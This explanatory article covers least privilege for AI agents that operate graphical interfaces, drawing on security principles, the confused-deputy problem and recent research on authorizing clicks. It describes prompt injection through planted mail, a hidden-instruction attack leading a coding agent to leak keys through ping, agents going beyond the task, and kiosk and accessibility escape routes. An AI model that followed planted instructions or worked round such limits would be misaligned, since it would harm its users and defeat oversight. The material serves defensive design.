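# Least privilege for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces

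## What is least privilege, and what does it mean for an agent that clicks and types?

The principle of least privilege is a rule in computer security that a person or program should have only the access needed for their task. For example, a clerk who prints payslips should not be able to change salaries, and neither should the program that prints them. Security engineers have applied the rule for half a century, first to shared mainframes and later to other systems, including web servers and phone apps.

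A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that does tasks through a graphical user interface, reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer one. Such an agent is attractive because it can use almost any application that a person can, without help from the application's developer. But it fits the principle of least privilege badly, because it starts out able to do more or less what the person at the keyboard could do, and hardly any task requires all of that.

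### The principles

The classic statement of least privilege is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial written when many users shared one machine. Three of its eight design principles matter most for GUI agents.

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. For example, a neighbour who waters the plants gets the front-door key but not the combination to the safe. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse.

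*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless there is a reason to permit it, even in cases nobody thought about. A wedding with a guest list works this way, whereas a bar that posts photographs of banned customers admits anyone not pictured. The guest list is safer because wrongly excluded people report the mistake. A cousin left off the list will complain at once, while a banned customer whose photograph is missing may get in without anyone noticing.

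*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. In an office, this would mean that every door reads a person's badge each time, rather than a guard checking it once in the lobby each morning. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since.

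They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than laws, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but its designers should be able to say why.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Traditional desktop systems do little to apply least privilege to the programs a person starts. Each program runs with all of that person's permissions, so a photo viewer can delete a tax return. This is usually called ambient authority. The permissions are always available, and the program never has to specify which of them an action relies on.

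*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the standard story of how this goes wrong, which is true apart from some details. About eleven years earlier, Hardy's employer, the computer-timesharing company Tymshare, ran a compiler (a program that translates source code) for its customers. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

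In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler had some authority from each of two parties and no way to tell the system which authority to use for a given request. No line of its code was at fault. The obvious fixes fail. The compiler could block writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. It could block writes to the whole directory, but some customer might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare's rules for when a program might open a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

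Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The customer hands the compiler a ticket for one output file, and the compiler holds its own ticket for the statistics file. A customer who has no ticket for the billing records cannot hand one over, and the compiler never has to work out whose authority it is using.

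A GUI agent is also a deputy. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that separating the roles in a task recreates Hardy's problem, since the user who requests it, the agent that picks the actions, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. The service often cannot distinguish between these parties. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for the feature in its Codex app, tells users that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account.

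Hardy's case is not an exact match. His compiler had two sources of authority, while a GUI agent on someone's desktop generally has only that person's. But the agent takes direction from both the person's request and the text on the screen. There is also no obvious way to give it access to only a specific item, because a mouse pointer works on everything in view.

### One turn of the loop

The agent itself is a model in a loop with an ordinary program that can see and operate the computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, sets out the cycle, and other GUI agents follow much the same one:

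1. The program gives the model a view of the screen. This may be a screenshot, or an accessibility tree (a structured list of the windows, buttons and text fields on display, which operating systems provide for screen readers), or both.
2. The model compares the view with the task and chooses an action.
3. The program turns the choice into an input event, such as a mouse click, and the operating system delivers it to whatever is at that spot.
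4. The program takes a new screenshot and the cycle starts again, until the model judges the task finished.

In Anthropic's worked example, the user asks for a picture of a cat. The model writes that it will open the web browser and sends a left click at coordinates (512, 742). The computer carries out only the click, which is specified by those two numbers.

Models can also send several actions at once. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model clicks on a spot, types "pictures of cats" and asks for a screenshot, all in one response. The words go into whatever field the click selected, and the model does not see the screen again until the end of the batch. If developers want a human to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic advises putting the check before each action in the batch, because one batch can complete a whole multi-step operation. Complete mediation requires a check on every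 action, so checking once per response is not enough.

An API (application programming interface) lets one program request a named operation from another. An API tool is a named function with defined parameters that an agent can call, such as "read message 12". The call specifies both the operation and the object, so a program can check it against a rule before anything happens. A shell command, which is a typed instruction for running software and moving files, falls in between. "Copy march.pdf to Invoices" specifies the operation and the files, but the same command line also accepts instructions for almost anything else the account can do. A click specifies neither the operation nor the object, which is why Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, think it makes no sense to write security policies at the level of clicks and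 keystrokes.

Agents often combine graphical control with other tools. Anthropic's sample request declares a shell tool alongside the mouse and keyboard, and Anthropic says Claude typically uses the two together. Limits on clicking therefore cover only part of what such an agent can do.

### What the agent asks for on a Mac

Someone who sets up a GUI agent on an Apple computer is asked to grant two permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility. OpenAI says that Screen Recording lets Codex see the target application and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate. The documentation for OpenClaw, another agent, lists both among the permissions that its computer control needs.

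The Accessibility permission exists for assistive software, which lets people who cannot use a mouse operate the computer by other means. The permission is broad because such software has to be able to operate everything. Apple's user guide page *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes it as letting an app access and control the Mac, and warns that it also gives the app access to contacts, calendar and other information. Apple is changing the names and boundaries of these permissions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that a test version of macOS 27.3 in November 2026 split a broader setting, "Device Control and Data Access", into "System & App Protection Override" and "Accessibility".

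The Accessibility switch that the user guide describes is on or off for each requesting app, with no setting for a single task. Under psychological acceptability, another of their eight principles, Saltzer and Schroeder warn that people will make errors if they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language. Here, a person who wants an agent to get one invoice has to decide whether a program may control the Mac.

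### The March invoice

Suppose, then, that a person asks a GUI agent to find the March invoice in a mail application and save the attachment to a folder called Invoices. It is a dull job, and a fair specimen of what people might want these agents for. Set beside what the person's account can do, the needs of the task look like this:

| Area | What the task needs | What the account also allows |
|---|---|---|
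| Mail | Search the mailbox, open the invoice message, save its attachment | Read everything else; send, forward and delete; set up automatic forwarding |
| Files | Create one file in Invoices | Read, overwrite or delete the person's other files |
| Other applications | Nothing | Use the browser with the person's logins; post in the company chat |
| Settings | Nothing | Change passwords; install software; give other programs new permissions |

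The agent's excess reach is everything in the right-hand column that it can bring about through some sequence of clicks and keystrokes. The last row deserves particular attention because some of the powers in it create further powers. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed this with files. To learn whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

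Even the middle column is approximate. The agent cannot find the invoice without seeing the senders and subject lines of other messages, and it may have to open two or three wrong ones first. The task therefore requires showing the agent some unrelated mail, and nobody can say exactly how much until the agent has looked.

A person or program also has to write the middle column. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions once and show them to the user at installation. An agent has no fixed purpose, so that person or program has to work out least privilege again for each request, from a sentence or two of ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and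 write in that comment box, and touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy.

### Why want a limit at all?

There are three separate worries, and people who argue about agent security do not always say which one they have in mind.

The agent may make a mistake, such as confusing last year's March invoice with this year's or clicking Delete instead of Archive. OpenAI advises users to cancel the task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window. Saltzer and Schroeder mainly had this kind of accident in mind.

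Text on the screen may also mislead the agent. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or a message, and the model may take them as its own. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A mailbox is risky for an agent with this weakness because anyone who knows the address can send it text. A message that matches the search for "March invoice" could tell the agent to forward the last fifty messages to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues describe such text as borrowing the user's authority, the same problem as in Hardy's example of the customer and the billing file. Anthropic says that it has trained Claude to resist these instructions and that it scans screenshots for them. It also says that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's, and it still recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges.

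The third worry is that the agent will go too far to complete the task, even if it has misread nothing and no attacker is involved. Say the March message has no attachment, only a link to the supplier's billing site. The agent signs in with a password saved in the browser, accepts new terms of service to continue, and downloads the invoice. Many people would be pleased, but others would be appalled to learn what they had agreed to. Christodorescu and colleagues give a milder case, in which an agent asked to summarize one GitLab issue finds that it depends on another and summarizes both. They think whether a change is welcome depends on where the new instruction came from and how far the task has moved. That seems right, but it leaves a good deal to judgement. A limit strict enough to prevent all such initiative will sometimes prevent help that the person wanted.

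Least privilege can prevent harm without anyone having to determine which of these causes is at work. An agent that cannot send mail will not send it by mistake, on a stranger's orders or out of zeal. But some of these causes require stronger limits than others. A confirmation box may be enough to catch a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that such a safeguard has "little value in providing protection" against an attacker if someone can deliberately get round it. An agent that treats a blocked route as one more obstacle to the task may also get round it, without any ill will. Even a well-made limit cannot prevent some harms. For example, an agent that saves a forged invoice into the right folder has used only the permissions its task needed.

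## Why is a click harder to authorize than an API call?

Keeping an agent to the invoice task requires a program, here called the checker, that allows or blocks each action before it happens. The person who set the task cares about an action's effects, meaning whatever it changes or leaks, such as a file saved, a message deleted, or fifty emails forwarded to a stranger. The checker has to decide before those effects occur, so it has to predict them from the request.

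An API call makes this fairly easy, because the call names a function and gives its arguments. A GUI agent's requests consist of input primitives, the basic acts on an interface, such as a click at a point, a keystroke or a scroll. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, point out that a click may read an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. What it lands on depends in turn on what happens to be on the screen. This is the action-effect gap, and a short formula captures it:

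*effect = h(state, input)*

The input is the click or keystroke. The state is everything else the result depends on, such as which window is in front, what the user has selected there and which account is logged in. The function *h* represents how the software turns the state and input into an effect. The checker has the exact input and, if it is given a screenshot, part of the state. It doesn't have *h*, so it can only estimate the effect from how similar software behaves.

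To be safe, a checker should allow an input only if its effect would be acceptable in every state consistent with the information the checker has. If it has only the coordinates of a click, any application might be open, and in some of them a click at (512, 742) deletes something. The checker therefore has to refuse every click, and the agent can do nothing. Without that standard, the checker has no grounds for refusing any click, so the agent can do whatever the mouse can reach. Meng and colleagues consider a rule between these extremes that allows clicks only at (246, 1023), but they dismiss it as nonsensical because the same spot means different things on different websites, in different states of one website and at different screen resolutions.

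The formula applies to API calls too. Which message `delete_message(12)` deletes depends on which one is number 12. But whatever the state, the call either deletes one message or fails, and it never sends one. The input therefore determines most of an API call's effect, but almost none of a click's.

### The invoice task, twice

With suitable tools, the agent could fetch the March invoice in three calls:

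```
search_messages(query="invoice March")
read_message(id=8841)
save_attachment(message=8841, attachment=1, folder="Invoices")
```

A checker can compare each call with a rule. The agent may search freely, read only messages that the search returned, and write only new files in Invoices. The rules don't need to cover sending mail, because the agent has no tool that sends it.

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to apply at five levels. Here they are for the invoice task, with API tools and with a mouse and keyboard:

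| Level | API tools | Mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory: which tools the agent can see | Search, read and save | Click, type and scroll, which together operate every control on the screen |
| Invocation: whether this step needs this tool | No reading until a search has found something | Nearly every step needs a click |
| Argument: which object, recipient, path or amount | Only messages from the search; only the folder Invoices | Only whole numbers that fall within the screen |
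| Data: how much comes back to the model | Sender, subject and date of each match | Everything in the picture |
| Delegation: what a helper agent inherits | Access to one message | The mouse |

The API column describes an ideal. Surapani and colleagues write that the permissions people attach to access tokens, such as `email.send` or `files.read`, are much coarser. These permissions don't specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant, who may receive a message or when the task is over. An agent with `files.read` can open the tax return as easily as any GUI agent. Somebody still has to write the narrower rules, but with an API those rules can refer to functions and arguments.

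Now take the same task as a log of what a GUI agent sends:

```
click (412, 88)
type  "invoice march"
press Return
click (390, 214)
click (1106, 640)
click (880, 702)
```

Suppose that in this run the agent clicked the search box, searched, opened the first match, clicked Save Attachment and confirmed the folder, as intended. If the user had made the window a little wider beforehand, the action on the fifth line of the log might have hit Delete and the one on the sixth might have confirmed the deletion, but the log would be identical.

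The effect of the typed words also depends on the state of the interface, even though they look more informative than the clicks. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes one agent that sends a search query before bringing the browser to the front, and another that types before selecting the chat field. If a chat window is in front, typing "invoice march" and pressing Return sends those words to a colleague.

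The blog post *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* describes an everyday limit that people might want, which is to let an agent draft an email but not send it. The post recommends withholding the ability to send rather than trusting the agent to refrain. If the agent works through API tools, this only requires leaving the send function off its list. An agent that uses a mouse has no separate send function to remove, because it presses Save Draft and Send with the same kind of click.

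### What the checker would have to know

One answer is to translate every action into a description of its effect and check the description. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes this for agents that mix clicks, commands and API calls. The description covers who is acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient, the fields and quantities, the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the stored state that the action depends on, and where the effect finally occurs. For the fifth line of the log, it might be "save attachment 1 of message 8841 to Invoices, no recipient".

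A program cannot infer any of that from two coordinates, but a model with a screenshot can infer much of it, since it can read the button and see which message is open. How well do models judge an action when they have roughly the same information as a person at the screen?

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well models judge whether a proposed action is appropriate, irrelevant or unsafe. Each model received the user's instruction, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the action, the same information human annotators had used to label the 324 actions. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the annotators 79.9% of the time, and three others agreed between 58% and 63% of the time. These models date from late 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

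The checkers seem to have struggled most when the danger came from the computer's state rather than from how the action looked, though the sample is small. On 49 ordinary steps from ordinary tasks, the best checker made no errors. Another 58 steps came from tasks in which the researchers had changed the computer's contents so that a natural shortcut would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history that also holds visits to other sites. Clearing the whole history would remove the YouTube entries but also delete the rest. On these 58 steps, the four checkers scored between 43% and 57%. The annotators had labelled 31 of the steps as appropriate, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 53%, better than three of the four.

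Checking the result after an action helps only with some effects, because a check can't undo an action such as sending an email. In the agent system that *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes, a "success" mark on a click means that the system delivered the click to the stated coordinates. The model has to judge from a new screenshot whether the click had the intended effect. The agent can also use code to open and inspect a saved file, which would be a good way to confirm that an invoice is in its folder.

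### Why the checker does not know it

Nobody publishes a machine-readable list of what each control in a graphical application does. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that APIs and command-line programs come with specifications good enough to write security rules from, but graphical applications do not. An application's code connects each button to a function, and Gong and colleagues recover some of these connections by analysing the code, but a checker outside the application has access only to the button.

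A model can also be trained to estimate *h* from examples. The system in *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next Excel screen for each click an agent is considering. When the task was to password-protect a workbook, the system predicted the screen that would follow each of several clicks, and the agent chose "Protect Workbook". This approach is promising for effects that appear on the screen, but less useful for those that don't, such as a copy of the workbook being sent to someone else.

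Developers often leave controls without a name that software can read. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined the accessibility trees in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. Among elements that needed a written description because they showed no text of their own, 57% had one. The share was 72% for buttons and 27% for input controls such as text fields and switches. Some of the unlabelled images may have been decoration, so the true overall share is probably a bit higher. In a similar collection from 2017, the overall share was 18%, but the two collections cover different apps, so the difference is weak evidence of progress.

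The same researchers also had to work out which control each recorded click had hit, because the recordings gave only coordinates. They took the innermost element at that point in the tree. In 44% of cases the tree did not list that element as clickable, so they assigned the click to a clickable element that contained it. In another 18% they found no clickable element to assign it to. The recordings showed people successfully using ordinary apps, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

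Even when a button has a label, the label may mislead. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rate the risk of actions on real websites. The models rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk because of the word, although clicking it on that site did not necessarily place an order. These were older models, but a stronger model that has never seen the site also has to guess whether another page comes before the payment.

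**Effects spread over several steps.** Zheng and colleagues describe an agent filling in a US passport application. Typing into the form commits the user to nothing, and the legal consequences begin when the agent clicks Submit. The checkers tended to flag the harmless steps in the middle. A checker can also miss a harmful step. To forward all of someone's mail to another address, an agent might open Settings, type the address, tick a box and click Save. A checker that judges one click at a time can't distinguish that click on Save from the one in the invoice task. It would need a record of what the agent typed and a way to tell that the box controls more than a matter of taste, such as the toolbar's colour.

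The model chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the screen may change before the click arrives. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured a mean delay of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the click, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2, on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In that time, a new message may push the list down by one row, so that the agent opens the wrong email. A button may also stay in place while its effect changes. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) gives the example of a price that refreshes after the agent has decided to buy, while the button that confirms the purchase looks the same.

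A checker can inspect the screen again just before the click. The system in *Secure-CUA* (2026) stops an action when it detects that the screen has changed since the model saw it. This leaves less time for the screen to change unnoticed, but pages change slightly all the time as advertisements and other parts load. Stopping for every change would interrupt the agent often, so a checker that ignores small changes needs a way to identify the ones that matter.

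A software update can move a button, rename it or change what it does, and a website's owner can make such a change without telling anyone. Gong and colleagues therefore include a procedure for revising their rules when an application gains new features. Zhu and Wang limit their guarantees to a fixed, versioned set of software in which somebody has registered every route to an effect. That is a reasonable way to get a proof, but most people's computers don't meet those conditions.

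Even if a checker could predict a click's effect perfectly, it would still have to determine whether the task calls for that effect. As in the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, no developer has written down beforehand what the task calls for, so somebody has to infer it from the wording of the request.

Models can write the rules, but not very consistently. When Gong and colleagues had a model generate rules for the same function several times, on the setting meant to make its output repeatable, the results had an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 would be identical. Models seem to do better at choosing among existing rules. Meng and colleagues report that models picked and filled in the right ready-made policies for a user's request with over 94% accuracy.

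### Is a shell any better?

Many API tools, though, are nearly as hard to limit as a graphical interface. Surapani and colleagues mention tools with names like `execute_command`, whose descriptions leave out the side effects. A checker reading such a call can determine only that it executes a command, not what side effects the command will have. A general database tool has the same problem, since one function may fetch a single order or the whole salary table, depending on the query.

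Shells are hard to restrict even when someone has reviewed the commands one by one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name on the internet. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them into that name, so the lookup sent the keys out.

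Several obstacles to checking clicks also affect well-defined tools. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's behaviour may drift from its description, which is the update problem again. They also note that a call to `send_email` can have valid arguments while the body contains customer data from a different task. Zhu and Wang point out that a code repository's name may come to refer to something else between an API call's approval and its execution.

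*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of shell commands and code edits, suggests a better way to classify actions, by whether a program can check them against the content they apply to. It concludes that a program can make an action safe with little overhead if this check is possible, and that errors go unnoticed if it isn't. For example, an instruction to replace "total: 40" with "total: 45" does nothing if that text has gone, but an instruction to replace line 12 overwrites whatever is on that line by then. A click at (1106, 640) is like the second instruction because it acts on whatever is at those coordinates when it happens.

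Accessibility trees can make some clicks easier to authorize. *Tactile* (2026) explains that the tree may give an element's role, name, current state and supported actions, which separates what the element is from where it appears. An agent could then ask to press the button called Save Attachment in the mail application, and the request would fail if there were no such button. Such a request is close to an API call. Zheng and colleagues found that models without special training mostly judged risk better from the tree than from a screenshot, although their specially trained models did best with screenshots.

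But the tree's quality depends on the developer's labels, and *Tactile* falls back on coordinates where the tree is inadequate. The tree also describes controls rather than their effects. In the mail-forwarding example, it would correctly report a button called Save, but not what clicking it would do.

### What is particular to interfaces

Changing state, software updates, vague descriptions and tasks stated in ordinary language make authorization harder for every kind of agent. Graphical interfaces make most of these problems worse, but a GUI agent working in a well-labelled application may still be easier to check than an agent with an unrestricted shell.

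Only graphical interfaces seem to prevent an administrator from removing one power from the agent's own set of actions while leaving the others. An administrator can drop `send_message` from a list of tools, or uninstall a program that an agent could otherwise run from a shell. But to stop an agent that controls a mouse from clicking Send, the administrator has to change something outside the agent's set of actions, such as the application, the account or the operating system.

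An agent that works by sight also has to see the screen to know where to click, and the screen may show private messages and notifications unrelated to the task. An API call can return one message and nothing else.

Christodorescu and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that existing designs for fine-grained access control suit agents whose tools have well-defined meanings, while agents that use computers, browsers and phones are "not amenable to such system designs". That seems right about designs that check the agent's own actions, but the check could come later. The same paper points to *ceLLMate*, which ignores the click and checks the request that the browser then sends to the website. Those requests have recognisable meanings, such as "add a login key to this GitLab account". However, an agent that overwrites a spreadsheet on the user's own disk may send no such request.

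## How does an agent reach functions that nobody meant to give it?

An administrator who cannot stop an agent from clicking Send can still choose which applications are open when it starts. For the invoice task, that might mean opening only the mail application. Whether this helps depends on what the agent can reach from there, and it can usually get far beyond the mail application.

### The interface as a graph

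Software testers were treating interfaces as graphs, meaning sets of points with arrows between them, long before GUI agents existed. *GUI ripping* (2003) describes how to extract such graphs automatically from a running program. *Agent+P* (2025) presents a version for AI agents, in which each point is a screen, defined by the actions available on it. Each arrow is a move from one screen to another, labelled with the control that causes the move and the action the agent takes on it.

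To find everything an agent can reach, begin with the screen it starts on and add every screen that one of its controls leads to. Then add every screen that those lead to, and carry on until nothing new appears. Call the functions available on all these screens *R*, for reachable, and the functions that the task needs *N*. Excess reach is the difference:

*excess reach = R − N*

*R* depends on both the software and the starting state. A mail application may offer little beyond a login page when the user is signed out.

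Here is a constructed example. Suppose the mail application has 12 screens with 96 controls between them, and count each control as one function.

| Screens | Controls | Needed for the invoice | Excess | Excess controls that lead out of the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox; search results | 22 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Message | 13 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Save dialog | 9 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Compose; attachment preview; print; contacts | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
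| Settings: general, accounts, forwarding, add-ins | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 96 | 5 | 91 | 3 |

The five controls the task needs are the search box, the matching message, Save Attachment, the Invoices folder and the button that confirms the save. The three that lead out of the mail program are a web link in the message, a button in the save dialog that opens the file manager, and a button in the attachment preview that opens the file in another program. A rule that kept the agent on the four screens the task passes through would still leave it 39 controls it doesn't need, including two of the three that lead out of the program.

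Real applications are much bigger. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, report that Microsoft Office has more than 5,000 controls. They built a system that lets a model name a control, then works out and performs the clicks needed to reach it from whatever screen is open. They built it to save the model effort, but it also shows that an agent's starting screen does little to limit which controls it can reach.

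*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap in the operating system, using tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. Agents and people doing these tasks used roughly a quarter of the more than 400 available system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system) and a tiny fraction of the more than 100,000 files. These counts are only a rough guide to excess access, since the system call that saves an invoice can also overwrite a tax return.

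### Why counting controls does not measure harm

The 91 excess controls vary in risk. One might change the colour of the toolbar, while another might forward all incoming mail to a stranger. An administrator who removed every excess control except the forwarding one would cut the number of excess controls by 99% but keep one of the worst risks. Each exit also leads to another program with its own graph, so the true *R* is far larger than 96.

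A single control can also perform several functions. An agent saving a file needs the button that confirms the save, but the same button may replace an existing file if the name in the box is different. Wang and colleagues give an example from Word, where the same cell in the colour picker changes the colour of the text, its outline or its underline, depending on which menu opened the picker.

Several controls may also have the same effect. If a Delete button, a menu entry and a key all delete a message, an agent that loses two of them can still delete messages with the third. Zhu and Wang list 60 routes to 12 families of effects in their reference set-up, which covers five kinds of interface. Some harms require a combination of controls. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that steps which look innocuous individually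 can add up to something nobody would have approved.

It would be more useful to know which harmful effects are in *R* and how many routes lead to each. Without a published list of what each control does, somebody has to explore the application to find out. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) describes an AI explorer that maps Android apps by trying their controls. For safety, the explorer does not go through with payments, logins, publishing or sharing outside the app, though it may mark those controls as boundaries. It also leaves settings screens until it has covered the app's main functions. Both choices make sense for a benchmark of ordinary tasks, but they leave the map least complete for the functions where excess access matters most.

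### The routes out

People who run kiosks, such as public browsing terminals, have dealt with much the same problem for years. A visitor has a keyboard and mouse, or a touchscreen, and should be able to use only one application. Windows has a feature for this called Assigned Access, which can run a single application in full screen or limit the user to a defined list, according to Microsoft's *What is Assigned Access?* Microsoft also publishes advice on which applications to choose, and much of it is about ways a user could get out of them.

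An agent most commonly reaches unintended functions through controls next to the ones it needs. An Archive button may be beside Save Attachment, and a settings icon may appear on every screen. An agent that opens the settings to make the text larger will also come across the settings for signatures and forwarding. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* explains that graphical interfaces rely on layered menus and hidden states because they cannot display everything at once. Putting a function in a menu saves space but doesn't restrict access to it.

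Applications also use the operating system's dialogs for opening, saving, printing and sharing. The dialog for saving the March invoice also shows the person's other folders. Microsoft warns kiosk owners that an application with a file picker lets users reach files and folders on the system. text/plain's *Lock down web browsing using Kiosk Mode* (2022), a blog post by a Microsoft program manager who used to work on Internet Explorer security, calls the file picker dialog a very common means of abusing kiosks. By default, the dialog can also download files from web addresses and launch programs. An administrator can block it in Microsoft's Edge browser, but then no website can prompt the user to upload a file. Blocking it would cause a similar problem in the invoice task, because the agent needs the dialog to save the attachment.

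Some links open other programs. A street address in a calendar may open a map, and a phone number may start a calling application. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* acknowledges that a link in a mail application may open a browser that the user never approved for Claude. Assigned Access prevents a kiosk application from launching others, and Microsoft advises against choosing applications designed to launch other programs. On a personal computer, though, the owner generally wants links to open other programs.

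Many programs also let users write or run code. Spreadsheets have macro editors for automating repeated tasks, such as formatting the same table every month, and web browsers have developer tools for inspecting and changing a page. These tools expand *R* from the functions that developers built to anything the agent can write code to do, within the permissions of the program that runs the code. According to the text/plain post, access to the underlying operating system is the most important thing to prevent on a kiosk, because a hostile user who can run commands there can typically defeat every other restriction.

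Keyboard shortcuts are easy to overlook because they need no visible control. The shortcut for printing may work on a screen with no Print button. Wang and colleagues left shortcuts out of their graph because clicks can usually achieve the same effects. That is reasonable when the goal is to reach a function, but an administrator who wants to close one off has to block both the click and the shortcut. Microsoft notes that some standard shortcuts for switching and closing windows still work when Assigned Access limits a user to a list of applications. Administrators can add a keyboard filter, but according to the blog text/plain, it blocks a shortcut throughout Windows, even in programs where the shortcut is harmless.

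An agent can also reach functions through accounts that are already signed in, because a saved session lets it past a login page that would otherwise stop it. If a shop remembers a person's address and card, an agent can reorder printer paper in a couple of clicks, just as that person could. Huang and colleagues list browser cookies, access keys and connections to internal company services among the things that desktops commonly hold. An inventory of the mail application's 96 controls would include none of these, but they determine what an agent can do once it has followed a link to the browser. For kiosks in public places, Microsoft recommends a local account with the least privileges, since a company account might give an attacker access to other resources on the company's network. That is good advice for a kiosk, which can do without anyone's personal data, but an agent that fetches invoices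 needs access to somebody's mailbox.

Kiosk advice accounts for hostile users, with good reason. The text/plain post describes a 2008 conference session where a speaker broke out of two dozen kiosk packages, each in under two minutes. An agent looking for an invoice is not trying to escape and presumably uses none of these routes on most runs, but they remain available if it makes a mistake or follows someone else's instructions.

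Kiosk owners can also choose an application that does very little. Microsoft's *Best practices for selecting an app for assigned access* (2013) cautioned against applications that needed the system's panels for printing, sharing or connecting to a network. It also advised against web browsers, because they had special permissions. Microsoft now supports Edge as a kiosk application, with a special mode and many policies that restrict it. Kiosk owners can therefore narrow even a very broad program, although text/plain says that kiosk browsing still does not count as a security boundary. Somebody who shares a mail application with an agent has less room to narrow it, because that person may want the functions that the agent should not have.

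### Controls that only look closed

Developers often hide a control or grey it out, usually for harmless reasons. A login button, for example, may stay grey until the user types a name. *Hidden GEMs* (2016), a talk abstract from TU Wien Informatics, explains that these settings are useful visual cues but that developers often misuse them to enforce access rules. A company might grey out an export button for junior staff and assume that they cannot export anything.

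*Finding and Exploiting Access Control Vulnerabilities in Graphical User Interfaces* (Mulliner, 2014) presents a study by Mulliner, William Robertson and Engin Kirda. They looked for what they called GUI element misuse, or GEMs, in three business applications for Windows. They first created accounts with different privileges in each application. A program then explored the interface once for each level of privilege, recording every control and whether it was visible, enabled and editable. Any control that differed between accounts, such as a "New Article" button that was grey for one and active for another, was a candidate for misuse. The program then changed each candidate's settings from outside the application and tested whether the control worked.

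In one application, only a greyed-out button prevented a user from exporting the database. Another created its user-management window at startup and kept it hidden. After someone switched to the administrator's account and back, a hidden window in that application still contained the administrator's password. The third relied on read-only text fields to protect database records. Some suspected flaws were false alarms because the application had a real check behind the control.

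Three applications from 2014 are weak evidence of how common the problem is today, but the mistake is instructive. The developers had assumed that nothing outside their program could change its controls. The check belongs in the code that exports the data, so that it applies however the request arrives, as complete mediation requires.

An agent that only clicks is less of a concern, since a click on a greyed-out button normally does nothing. But an agent that also has a shell may be able to change a control's settings or read the contents of a hidden window, so a greyed-out control may still be in its *R*. Administrators could also adapt the researchers' method to compare the interface shown to an agent's account with the one shown to an administrator, then check whether the application enforces the differences.

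*A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014) examined the accessibility ("a11y") features of Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4, and described twelve attacks, eleven of them new. Many relied on the same weakness. Operating systems often protect a risky operation by asking the person to confirm it, usually with a click, but accessibility software can produce clicks too. If the system treats those clicks as the person's own, a program can request permission and then grant it to itself.

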